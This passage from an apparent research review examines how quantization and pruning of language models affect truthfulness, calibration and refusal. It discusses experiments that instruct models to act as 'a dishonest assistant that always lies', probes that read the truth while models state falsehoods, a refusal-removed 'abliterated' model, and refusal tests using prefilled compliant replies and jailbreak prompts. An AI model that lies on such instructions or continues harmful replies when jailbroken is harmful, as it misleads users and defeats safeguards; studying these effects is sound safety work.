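"Either" statements were too hard for some of the small models to show the effect of quantization. The original Llama-3.1-8B labelled only 55.9% of them correctly, close to chance, so its accuracy had little room to fall. In larger models, "either" statements showed losses that were much less visible on plain statements. The accuracy of a 2-bit build of Llama-3-70B fell from 98.1% to 96.3% on plain statements but from 91.4% to 68.8% on "either" statements.

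### TruthfulQA

For TruthfulQA, Fu and colleagues showed each model six example answers and told it to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply was truthful and whether it was informative. A model that always declined would score 100% for truthfulness and 0% for informativeness. Fu and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, which measures how often the model gives the best answer the highest probability.

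In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same questions and judge to test models after removing half of each model's weights with Wanda. Their results appear alongside those for the quantized models.

| Model | Build | Multiple choice (%) | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B | original | 33.5 | 67.8 | 57.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | AWQ, 4-bit | 33.0 | 64.7 | 55.3 |
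| Llama-2-13B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 30.9 | 64.4 | 52.8 |
| Llama-2-13B | Wanda, 50% | 24.1 | 60.1 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | original | 38.6 | 60.1 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ, 4-bit | 36.5 | 59.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 36.3 | 59.2 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQLM, 2-bit, one codebook | 31.9 | 59.7 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQLM, 2-bit, two codebooks | 30.6 | 56.2 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wanda, 50% | 29.2 | 55.1 | 23.7 |

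The 4-bit builds of Llama-2-13B gave 26 and 28 fewer truthful replies out of 817 than the original (drops of 3.2 and 3.5 points). If a fifth of the labels flipped, the standard error of the net shift would be about 1.6 points, so these drops would be about two standard errors, which is suggestive evidence for a single model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the changes at 4 bits are too small to distinguish from chance. Pruning half the weights caused larger drops in both models, of 5.0 and 7.7 points in truthful replies and about 9 points on multiple choice.

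The informative column also roughly indicates whether a model declines to answer when it is uncertain. The one-codebook 2-bit build of Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the original on multiple choice, which suggests that it had lost some knowledge. Yet it gave informative replies to 44.2% of the questions, compared with 27.5% for the original. A model with less knowledge should decline more often under these instructions, so compression may have made this one less likely to decline when uncertain.

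The labels are too uncertain to settle the point. The original model's truthful and informative shares add up to 87.6%, so GPT-4o must have rated at least 12.4% of the model's replies as neither. "I have no comment" should count as truthful, so some of the uninformative replies were not clean refusals to guess.

Fu and colleagues also multiply the share of truthful replies by the share of informative ones to get a combined score. The 2-bit build scores 26.4% and the original 16.5%, even though the 2-bit build's replies were no more truthful. Truthfulness and informativeness are not independent, because declining to answer makes a reply truthful but uninformative, so the combined score does not give the share of replies that are both.

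### A damaged model can look more truthful

Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by using trained classifiers to directly count the replies that are both truthful and informative. Their results show that the truthful share alone can be misleading. Magnitude pruning of 60% of Llama-2-7B's weights raised the truthful share of its replies from 37.6% to 61.1%, but lowered the informative share from 92.7% to 41.5% and the share that were both from 30.2% to 16.0%. The pruned model made fewer false claims mainly because it gave less information. Multiplying its truthful and informative shares would have given 25.4% instead of 16.0%, hiding much of the decline.

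Removing up to 30% of the weights from Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B did little harm to the joint score. None of the four pruning methods lowered it by more than 1.2 points.

Xu and colleagues also tested Tülu-2-7B, a version of Llama-2-7B trained to follow instructions. That training raised the joint score from 30.2% to 49.7%, a gain of 19.5 points. After 50% unstructured pruning, Tülu scored 34–39% and Llama 24–28%, depending on the method, which reduced the gain to 9–12 points. With 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ, the gain was still about 15 or 16 points. Truthfulness acquired late in training may therefore be more fragile than truthfulness learned earlier, although Tülu's larger drop could also reflect its higher starting score.

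Instruction training after pruning did not solve the problem. Xu and colleagues trained their own version of Tülu, which scored 57.7% unpruned. Eight copies pruned before training averaged 38%, and eight pruned after training averaged 40%. The copies pruned before training were much better at conversation, however, averaging 5.1 out of 10 on MT-Bench against 3.0 for the others. Training can evidently restore fluent, helpful replies without making them any more truthful.

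Individual results varied widely, so these averages are more useful than the result from any single build. Pruning half the weights with SparseGPT left the home-made Tülu at 57.5% but lowered the published Tülu-2-7B to 37.2%.

Compressing a larger model again compared well with using a smaller one. An 8-bit Tülu-2-13B, which needs about as much memory as the 16-bit Tülu-2-7B, scored 55.6%. Xu and colleagues give the smaller model's score as 32.3% in their discussion but 49.7% in their detailed results, which makes the larger model's advantage about 6 points instead of 23.

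### A decoding method that recovers some truthfulness

DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers) changes how a model chooses its next word without changing any weights. It compares the final layer's probabilities with those from an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has risen. The method is based on the idea that factual knowledge tends to emerge in later layers. Suppose an early layer gives "grow" a probability of 0.5 and "pass" 0.1, and the final layer gives them 0.5 and 0.4. Ordinary decoding picks "grow", but DoLa picks "pass" because its probability has quadrupled while that of "grow" has stayed the same.

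Fu and colleagues found that DoLa raised the share of truthful answers in every build they tried. In the 4-bit builds of Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share from 59.6% to 60.8% with AWQ and from 59.2% to 60.4% with GPTQ, slightly above the original model's 60.1% without DoLa. But DoLa raised the original's share more, to 64.1%, so the gap between the original and the 4-bit builds grew from less than 1 percentage point to more than 3 when both used DoLa. For Llama-2-13B, the gap narrowed a little, but the 4-bit builds with DoLa still scored below the original without it.

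DoLa's effect on multiple-choice results depends on the scoring rule. It made the original Llama-3.1-8B and its 4-bit builds slightly worse under the rule that counts only the best answer. It cut the gap between the original and the weaker 2-bit build from 9.2 points to 2.4 under another rule, which compares the total probability of the true options with that of the false ones. DoLa is best understood as a general aid to truthfulness, since it does not specifically undo the effect of rounding.

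### Answering from documents

Kharinaev and colleagues tested whether quantized models could answer questions from HotPotQA, a question set based on Wikipedia, when given one relevant document and two distracting ones. They checked whether each reply contained the right answer, and used an automatic scorer to rate how consistent the reply was with the relevant document, from 0 to 1.

| Build | Llama-3.1-8B: right answer (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: consistency | Mistral-7B: right answer (%) | Mistral-7B: consistency |
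| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 68.4 | 0.588 | 71.8 | 0.549 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 67.2 | 0.599 | 70.8 | 0.555 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 65.5 | 0.550 | 51.9 | 0.537 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 66.6 | 0.564 | 69.8 | 0.540 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 65.3 | 0.547 | 67.9 | 0.560 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 61.7 | 0.511 | 68.6 | 0.543 |

The QUIK build of Mistral, which also gave many more unsafe replies than the original, answered correctly less often by 20 points, but its consistency with the document barely changed. It apparently wasn't inventing more material that conflicted with the document. A reply can be fairly consistent with the document and still miss the answer if it is vague or picks the wrong detail from the right passage, so it would be inaccurate to count all of this build's misses as hallucinations.

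For Llama, both measures fell in the 2-bit builds. They fell furthest, to 58.7% and 0.444, in the uncompressed "abliterated" copy, whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues suggest a connection between a model's safety mechanisms and its factual reliability. A simpler possibility is that the editing also did some general damage.

Summaries need a similar check, because a model can add details that are not in the source text. Xu and colleagues had compressed models summarize BBC articles and scored each summary by how many word pairs it shared with a reference summary. That score cannot distinguish an invented detail from a true one that the reference summary words differently.

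### Are quantized models easier to lead into lying?

The title *Quantized but Deceptive?* refers to another experiment, in which Fu and colleagues placed an instruction before each true-or-false statement. The instruction told the model that it was an honest assistant, that it was an AI assistant judging correctness, or that it was "a dishonest assistant that always lies". GPT-4o reworded each of these five times, for 18 instructions in all. Accuracy stayed fairly stable under the honest and neutral instructions, but under the deceptive ones it varied widely with the wording, and the model often switched from right answers to wrong ones.

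Fu and colleagues conclude that quantization makes models noticeably susceptible to how a prompt is framed. Their evidence does not support this, because they describe the same instability in the full-precision models. They would need to show that framing misleads the quantized model more than the original. Suppose the original's accuracy falls from 97% under a neutral instruction to 40% under a deceptive one, and a 4-bit build's falls from 95% to 38%. Both fall by 57 points, so quantization has not made the model more susceptible. Fu and colleagues leave the effect of quantization on this susceptibility to later research.

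Accuracy under such an instruction is also a strange measure of honesty. A model that follows the instruction perfectly scores 0%, while a compressed version too damaged to follow it might answer at random, score 50%, and appear more truthful than the original. Comparing versions would require a separate test of how well each one follows harmless instructions.

Whether a model is dishonest when it obeys an instruction to reverse its answers depends on who is misled. It is dishonest by the definition used so far, but the person who typed the instruction knows the answers are reversed. If a company put the same instruction in a hidden prompt, the model would behave identically, but customers who took its answers at face value would come away with false beliefs. Neither case shows a model lying without being told to, which would be the more worrying effect of compression.

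Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, is closer to everyday use than explicit orders to lie. For example, a user might mention that some people believe a false claim and ask what the model thinks. Fu and colleagues suggest studying this kind of prompt in future work. Results for explicit orders to lie are a poor guide to sycophancy, because a model could firmly correct a mistaken user and still play a liar on request.

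### Whether the truth is still readable inside the model

To find out what the models represented while giving false answers, Fu and colleagues trained probes on activations from each layer, taken just before the model replied "True" or "False". They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by memorizing facts about one topic, such as cities. Accuracy rose through the lower layers of Llama-3.1-8B and levelled off near 100% in the upper ones. The accuracy curves were almost identical for the original model and its 4-bit AWQ version, and for one honest and three deceptive instructions. For simple statements, then, the truth remained easy to read from the activations after 4-bit rounding, even when the model said the opposite.

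A probe adds little when a model lies consistently, because a build that gets only 5% of a balanced set right must be able to tell true statements from false ones to avoid the right answer so reliably. Probes are more informative when a deceptive instruction produces a mixture of right and wrong answers. They can then show that the activations contained information that the reply did not reflect, but they do not prove that the model uses it. Fu and colleagues say that a model "knows" the truth if a straight boundary can separate its activations for true and false statements, which is a weaker condition than ordinary belief.

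Pruning affected the probes much more. In the pruning study, Fu and colleagues tested the probes on twelve sets of plain and negated statements. Removing half the weights with Wanda lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 77.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 94.2% to 87.2% in Llama-2-13B and from 92.9% to 84.6% in Mistral-7B. They trained new probes for the pruned models, so outdated probes did not cause the drop. On negated statements about cities, accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.4% to 73.3% with 40% of the weights removed, and only a little further with 50% removed.

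Part of the loss depended on the probe. One that handles negation separately lost about 8 points on Llama-3.1-8B instead of 12, falling from 93.2% to 85.6%. General damage to the model probably explains much of the rest. The same pruning cut its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from 82.5% to 60.5%. After pruning, its accuracy on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, was 51.9%, close to chance. A model that understands sentences less well will also represent their truth less clearly, so these results do not show that pruning is especially harmful to honesty.

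Fu and colleagues tried to protect the truth signal by removing fewer weights from the layers where true and false statements were easiest to separate. That rule alone worked no better than Wanda. Combining it with an existing method that spares layers containing many unusually important weights raised probe accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B from 77.8% to 80.8%, and truthful replies on TruthfulQA from 55.1% to 57.0%. Adding expanded TruthfulQA questions and answers to the tuning sample brought truthful replies to 57.9%, but this last gain was measured on the same questions.

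### Detecting hallucinations in 4-bit models

If a quantized model's hidden states still indicate whether its answer is true, a probe could warn users when the answer is false. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) tested such probes on 4-bit builds of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.90–0.92 on TruthfulQA, 0.92–0.96 on FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia), and almost 1 on two other datasets. AUROC is the chance that a probe rates a random true answer above a random false one, and guessing gives 0.5.

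The near-perfect scores are the least convincing. One of those two sets has 400 items based on only 78 facts, so the same facts almost certainly appeared in both training and testing. The other, HaluEval, supplies an evidence passage with each question, and a simple measure of attention in the model's first layer already reached 0.87–0.94 on it. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. But the first layer has done very little processing, and the true and false answers may also differ in length or wording.

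The study had no full-precision baseline, so it can't show how much of the signal quantization removed. It also trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, using answers from the benchmarks rather than the models. A probe that detects a false benchmark answer may not detect one the model wrote itself, because whatever led the model to write it may also have affected the activations the probe reads. Distinguishing ignorance from dishonesty in a compressed model requires probes that work on the model's own replies and, ideally, have been tested on topics they weren't trained on.

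## Calibration in compressed models

A model's own confidence is a simpler warning of a false answer than a probe, and it requires no access to the activations. The warning is useful only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence, and compression can change this even when the answers stay the same. In 4-bit models, calibration usually gets slightly better or slightly worse, though in a few builds it gets much worse. Removing whole layers can damage calibration far more. Rescaling the confidence repairs some of the damage, but if the model has lost the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, rescaling does not restore it.

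### What calibration error can hide

Expected calibration error, or ECE, starts by sorting answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width. Each bin has a gap between its average confidence and its share of right answers. ECE is the average size of these gaps, with more weight on fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Compression can change a model's confidence without changing its expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 0.95 and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.60 and are right 60% of the time. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.075. After compression, the first half have a confidence of 0.90 and are right 78% of the time, while the second half have a confidence of 0.55 and are right 58% of the time. The gaps are now 0.12 and 0.03, so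 the ECE is still 0.075, but every confidence has dropped by 0.05 and the second half, which was well calibrated, is now underconfident. A program that accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.92 would accept half of the original model's answers and none of the compressed model's.

ECE also doesn't measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but a user can't use its confidence to decide which answers to check. AUROC measures discrimination, as it does for probes. Here it is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half, so the model that is always 70% sure scores 0.5. In the example above, AUROC is 0.62 before compression and 0.61 after, so compression changed the level of confidence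 but hardly changed how well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

Most studies use multiple-choice questions and compute confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in each option. The result depends on how the researchers combine these probabilities. Suppose two possible endings of a story are each 20 tokens long, and the first has a log-probability that is higher by 0.2 per token. Summing the log-probabilities gives a difference of 4 and a confidence of 98% in the first ending, while averaging them gives a difference of 0.2 and a confidence of 55%. Expected calibration error (ECE) figures from studies with different scoring rules are therefore not comparable. For this reason, *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compares ECE only between versions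 of the same model.

People who use a chatbot usually see only its text, so they have to ask how sure it is. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of quantized models that read images, cites earlier findings that the confidence scores models state are systematically too high and mostly fall between 80 and 100. Quantization could shift the underlying probabilities without changing a stated score of 90, or it could lower that score to 70, so stated confidence needs to be tested separately.

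### An early study

In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the losses from quantization through a model's predicted probabilities, and believed they were the first to do so. They applied 4-bit GPTQ to BLOOM, OPT, LLaMA and Mistral models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and tested them on six sets of common-sense questions. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, mean confidence in the true answer fell from 56.8% to 53.7% for LLaMA-7B and from 61.1% to 59.7% for Mistral-7B. The BLOOM and OPT models of similar size lost about a percentage point or less.

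Quantization barely changed confidence in the chosen answer. LLaMA-7B's fell from 96.8% to 96.5%, and it was 95.1% even on wrong answers. Proskurina and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in each ending, which tends to produce such extreme values. When a model puts nearly all its probability on one option, its mean confidence in the true answer nearly equals its accuracy (56.8% and 56.9% for the original LLaMA-7B). The 3.1-point fall in mean confidence in the true answer therefore probably means that the quantized model chose wrong answers more often and was just as sure of them. Its calibration error on HellaSwag rose by 4.1 points, from 37.8%.

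Not all other models and tasks followed this pattern. On BoolQ, calibration error fell by about 3 points in the smallest BLOOM and OPT models. The clearest trend was that confidence changed most on answers in which the original model had low confidence, which are also the most likely to flip.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) also reports that accuracy fell while confidence stayed the same in two small models that answered by choosing a letter. From 16 bits to 4 bits, ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.33 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.24 to 0.28 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

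### Later models

Proskurina and colleagues tested base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that base models are typically well calibrated and that training on human preferences makes them poorly calibrated. The same drop in confidence can therefore worsen calibration in a base model and improve it in a chat model. Suppose compression lowers average confidence by 5 points and leaves accuracy at 70%. A base model that was 70% confident becomes 5 points underconfident, while a chat model that was 85% confident goes from 15 points overconfident to 10. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that the effect of quantization on calibration in vision-language models depended on whether they were underconfident or overconfident beforehand.

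Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared five models from four families at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At 4 bits, average confidence was slightly lower in most cases, with a few larger drops, such as 13% for Llama-2-7B on a set of toxic comments. Calibration error stayed the same or rose in the two Qwen2.5 models, tended to fall in Mistral-7B, and rose in some cases and fell in others in Llama-2-7B. Singh and Sajjad call the overall effect minor, but calibration error can stay low in a model that has become clearly worse if its accuracy and confidence fall together. Llama-2-7B's accuracy on the toxic comments fell by 14%, alongside the 13% drop in confidence.

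Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a wider comparison in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, testing eight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. ECE was worse than at full precision in 67% of the 72 model-benchmark pairings with NF4, and in 58–65% with GPTQ, depending on which of three ordinary tuning samples was used. A rate of 50% would mean no tendency either way. Accuracy fell in 76–85% of the pairings, so it suffered more consistently than calibration.

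They also compared confidence on right and wrong answers across six of the benchmarks:

| Build | Mean confidence when right (%) | Mean confidence when wrong (%) | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 84.2 | 70.7 | 13.5 |
| NF4, 4-bit | 83.5 | 71.0 | 12.5 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit, random questions as tuning sample | 80.6 | 68.2 | 12.5 |

GPTQ lowered confidence on both kinds of answer, while NF4 hardly changed overall confidence. Both methods made confidence slightly worse at separating the two kinds of answer, by about the same amount, which a comparison of average confidence would not have shown.

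### When the model starts to prefer "no"

Abbas and colleagues tested eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, quantized to 8 and 4 bits, on five question sets. Of the 80 changes in expected calibration error (ECE), 11 had a 95% interval that excluded zero, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and six of those 11 were improvements. In equivalence tests, 68 of the 80 changes passed with a tolerance of 0.03, and 48 passed with a tolerance of 0.02. This is direct evidence that quantization does little harm to calibration, though it covers only very small models and two formats.

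Calibration worsened most in SmolLM2-135M on BoolQ, where ECE rose by 0.154 at 4 bits. This model could barely do the task even at full precision, where the probability it gave to "yes" separated the questions whose answer was yes from the others with an AUROC of 0.517, close to guessing. Quantization cut its share of "yes" answers from 58% to 19%, when the correct share was 62%. Abbas and colleagues then added one constant to the model's preference for "yes", fitted on half of the questions and applied to the other half. With that correction, ECE was 0.031 lower than at full precision.

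A constant correction also removed the second-largest loss, 0.037 for Llama-3.2-1B on BoolQ. The model could do the task, with an AUROC of 0.77, but its share of "yes" answers had dropped from 48% to 38%. In both cases, the loss reflected a new preference for one label. This preference still gives users wrong answers, but it is simple to correct when every question has the same two options.

### Confidence that the model states

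In *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested token-based and stated confidence in 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models answered science and common-sense questions by choosing from a list and giving the answer in their own words. To measure token-based confidence, the researchers had each model judge whether an answer was correct and used its probabilities for "yes" and "no". To measure stated confidence, they showed the model several alternative answers it had produced and had it write a score.

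One question was which feature matters least to a beaver that builds its home in water. Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose the beaver's large, sharp teeth, and its stated confidence was 0.75. The stated confidence was also 0.75 when the model was quantized with bitsandbytes, a common library, but only 0.25 for the same answer when it was quantized with GPTQ.

Zhong and colleagues found that error rose in 41 of 48 comparisons with full precision, and they conclude that quantization consistently worsens calibration. But both of their error measures also respond to accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and the other measure is the average absolute difference. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its Brier score is 0.21 and its average absolute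 difference is 0.42. If its accuracy and confidence both fall to 68%, it is still perfectly calibrated, but both scores rise by 3.6%. About half of the 41 increases were no larger than that.

The larger increases are harder to dismiss. For stated confidence, the Brier score of the Llama GPTQ build rose by 48% on the science questions and 24% on the common-sense ones. With bitsandbytes, no model's score for stated confidence rose by more than 4%. Averaged over both kinds of confidence, the Brier score rose by 5% with bitsandbytes and 14% with GPTQ. Bitsandbytes may harm calibration less than GPTQ does, which would help explain why Abbas and colleagues and Singh and Sajjad, who used bitsandbytes, found so little harm. But the gap could equally be due to a few poor GPTQ builds, since Yang, Hou and colleagues found that NF4, a bitsandbytes format, worsened ECE at least as often as GPTQ did.

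Zhong and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters and found the problem at every size, so scale alone does not seem to remove it. All of these studies scored short answers, so they do not show how compression affects the confidence of reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer.

### Rankings of subjects

A developer might use a model's confidence to rank subjects by how well the model recognizes its own errors. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether this ranking stays the same after quantization. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and in Q5_K_M, a 5-bit format. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.

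Cacioli used AUROC, which measures discrimination directly, and the M-ratio, which adjusts for task difficulty. The M-ratio is meta-*d*′, which describes how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, divided by *d*′, which describes how well the model does the task. An M-ratio of 1 means confidence is as informative as the model's performance would predict.

| Subject | AUROC, 5-bit | AUROC, 16-bit | M-ratio, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit |
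| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arts | 0.710 | 0.680 | 0.606 | 1.542 |
| History | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.615 | 0.470 |
| Geography | 0.629 | 0.668 | 1.210 | 0.798 |
| Science | 0.619 | 0.643 | 1.352 | 1.436 |

Arts ranked last of the four subjects by M-ratio at 5 bits and first at 16 bits, while the AUROC ranking stayed the same. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two sets of M-ratios, but the correlation calculated from the table is −0.2. With only four subjects, either value is weak evidence. The unchanged AUROC ranking is also weak evidence, because two random rankings of four subjects match one time in 24, and the top three AUROCs at 16 bits were only 0.012 apart.

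Much of the reordering comes from *d*′, the denominator of the ratio. For arts, *d*′ was 0.891 at 5 bits and 0.559 at 16 bits, and that drop would raise the ratio by 59% even with meta-*d*′ unchanged. All the *d*′ values were below 1, and ratios with small denominators are unstable. The model also answered at a sampling temperature of 1, so some of the difference between formats may be sampling noise. A second run in the same format would show how much.

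Cacioli discovered the problem when an experiment failed. An earlier 5-bit test on other questions had ranked science last, with an M-ratio of 0.788, so Cacioli trained the model on science questions and then tested it at 16 bits. Training produced no detectable improvement, which Cacioli attributes to the change of format. But science ranked first on the new questions at 5 bits too. The M-ratio ranking of subjects can evidently change when only the questions change, so this experiment does not establish that quantization was the cause. In either case, AUROC is safer for comparing subjects.

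### Pruned models

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on eight datasets. ECE often got worse, and it sometimes varied widely while accuracy stayed steady. Llama-2-7B's accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative rose from 62.3% to 78.0% after one attention layer was removed, more likely because its preference between the two labels changed than because it understood the reviews better.

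*Sirius-Tiamat* describes an extreme case in a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among given options and does not chat. Deleting six layers changed only 0.9% of its decisions on familiar kinds of question, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. Checking only the decisions would have missed this loss of calibration.

Removing individual weights can leave a model with too little information to be confident about anything. Shihab, Habib and Mondal (2026) studied this in *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* using conformal prediction, which returns a list of possible labels instead of a single answer. The user runs the model on some questions with known answers and sets a threshold so that the list will contain the right label 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for any fixed model, however damaged, if the new questions resemble the old ones, but a worse model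 needs longer lists to meet it.

Shihab and colleagues removed half of Qwen2.5-1.5B's weights and had the model list possible labels for texts from 14 categories. The lists contained the right label about 90% of the time, as intended, but they averaged 11.2 labels after pruning with Wanda and 10.1 after SparseGPT, so they ruled out too few options to be of much use. Changing the pruning rules to use gradients to protect weights that affect the labels' scores shortened the lists to 9.0 labels for Wanda and 8.6 for SparseGPT. In a control experiment, a more general use of the same kind of gradient did almost as well as the modified Wanda, so most of Wanda's improvement did not depend on targeting calibration.

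### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to recalibrate a model. Like a sampling temperature, it divides the score of every option by a number *T* before converting the scores into probabilities, but it changes only the reported confidence. The developer chooses the *T* that fits best on a sample of questions. With two options, a *T* above 1 moves every confidence toward 0.5, and a *T* below 1 moves it away from 0.5. When *T* is 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81, and 0.60 becomes 0.55.

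Temperature scaling works well when a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, a single temperature fitted without labelled answers reduced the ECE of the model with six deleted layers from 39.2% to 3.6%. On a type of question the model had not seen in training, the same approach left an ECE of 7.1%. A temperature fitted with labels did slightly better on the familiar questions but left an ECE of 14.8% on the new type, so a correction can overfit to one type of question.

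A single temperature cannot correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. The compressed model in the first example should be less confident in half of its answers (0.90 confidence, 78% correct) and more confident in the other half (0.55 confidence, 58% correct). If each question has two options, a temperature of 1.74 lowers confidence in the first half to the correct 0.78, but also lowers confidence in the second half from 0.55 to 0.53. ECE falls from 0.075 to 0.026, although calibration gets worse for half of the answers.

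Temperature scaling also never changes which option ranks first, so it cannot undo a flip. With two options, it also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC stays the same. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026) tested temperature scaling on models that answer yes-or-no questions about pictures. The pruning in that study removes parts of the picture's encoding, not weights. The temperature fitted to the unpruned model did not suit the pruned versions, and it worsened the calibration of two that were already well calibrated. Fitting a new temperature to each version brought every ECE down to 0.07 or less, but one version's AUROC stayed at 0.674, compared with 0.801 for the unpruned model.

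A correction that also used the predicted answer raised the AUROC of every pruned version to at least 0.81, because most of these versions' errors were wrong "no" answers. The correction worked for the same reason as the constant that Abbas and colleagues added, but it has no direct equivalent for open-ended answers.

More flexible corrections can change the answers themselves. Yang, Hou and colleagues tried several that adjust each answer option separately. On their six benchmarks of answerable questions, these raised the quantized models' accuracy from 68% to about 70%, but lowered agreement with the original models' answers from 82% to about 77%. A developer who wants better answers may accept that, but it is a drawback for one who wants to rely on tests of the original model, because the compressed model becomes less like the one tested.

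### Other repairs

Zhong and colleagues trained 256 artificial tokens to place in front of every question, without changing the quantized weights. Error fell in 38 of 48 comparisons, but the average absolute error of Qwen2.5-7B's token-based confidence rose by 40–53%. The training questions came from the same two collections as the test questions. Part of the improvement also came from better answers. For example, one Mistral build's accuracy on common-sense questions rose from 55.5% to 71.7%. The comparison with temperature scaling is uninformative because that method's Brier score was about 0.25, which a model would get by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5.

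Another option for multiple-choice questions, described in *Bits or permutations?*, is to ask the same question with the answers in four different orders and average the probabilities. If the model's choice depends on the order, the average confidence drops, as it should. This lowered the ECE of the 4-bit model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.33 to 0.09, but took four times as much computation.

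Developers can also try to preserve a model's confidence during quantization. Yang, Hou and colleagues changed GPTQ's tuning sample and measured how often the quantized models agreed with the originals on whether a passage contained the answer to a question. Agreement was 74% with Wikipedia text and 85% with a sample in which three quarters of the examples were questions on which the original model was uncertain. On the six answerable benchmarks, however, the models quantized with that sample agreed with the originals 82% of the time, compared with 86% for NF4, which uses no tuning sample. With AWQ, Wikipedia text gave a lower ECE on the passage task than the sample of mostly uncertain questions did.

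Developers need to fit any confidence correction to the version of the model that people will use. They often let a model answer only when its confidence passes a threshold, which they set to keep the error rate below some limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this on science questions with three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, setting a new threshold for each version. The error rate stayed below the 10% limit every time. Quantization affected the share of questions the models answered more than it affected the error rate, so a compressed model can meet the same limit and still be less useful.

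## Comparing rounding error with other disturbances of the same size

Comparing a model's refusals before and after quantization cannot show whether the specific rounding errors changed them or whether any equally large change to the weights would have done so. Matched perturbations, which change the weights by the same amount as rounding but in a different pattern, can separate the two explanations. Kaya used them to study refusal in small chat models, after establishing which models quantization had changed at all.

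### The set-up

Kaya tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them. The standard 4-bit build used round-to-nearest with one scale for every 64 weights. Each build received the same requests as its original model and always generated the most likely next token.

In one test, Kaya began a compliant reply for the model to each of 562 harmful requests and checked whether the model continued it into harmful content. In the other, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself. A judge labelled the replies.

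An 8-bit build served as the baseline for harmless change. It changed 3–10% of the labels, but these changes largely cancelled out. When Kaya began the replies, the rate of harmful ones rose by 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 1.2 for each of the other two models, and all three confidence intervals included zero. Evidence that a 4-bit build weakened or strengthened refusal must therefore include a clear shift in this rate, not just many changed labels.

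Even the higher churn at 4 bits is hard to distinguish from ordinary sampling randomness. When Kaya turned sampling on, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of requests, while one run of the original and one of the 4-bit version disagreed on 19.4%.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

When the start of the reply was already written for the model, the original Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 18.0% of requests and the 4-bit build on 24.2%. The judge labelled only the 4-bit build's reply harmful on 68 requests and only the original's on 33, a net increase of 6.2 points for the 4-bit build.

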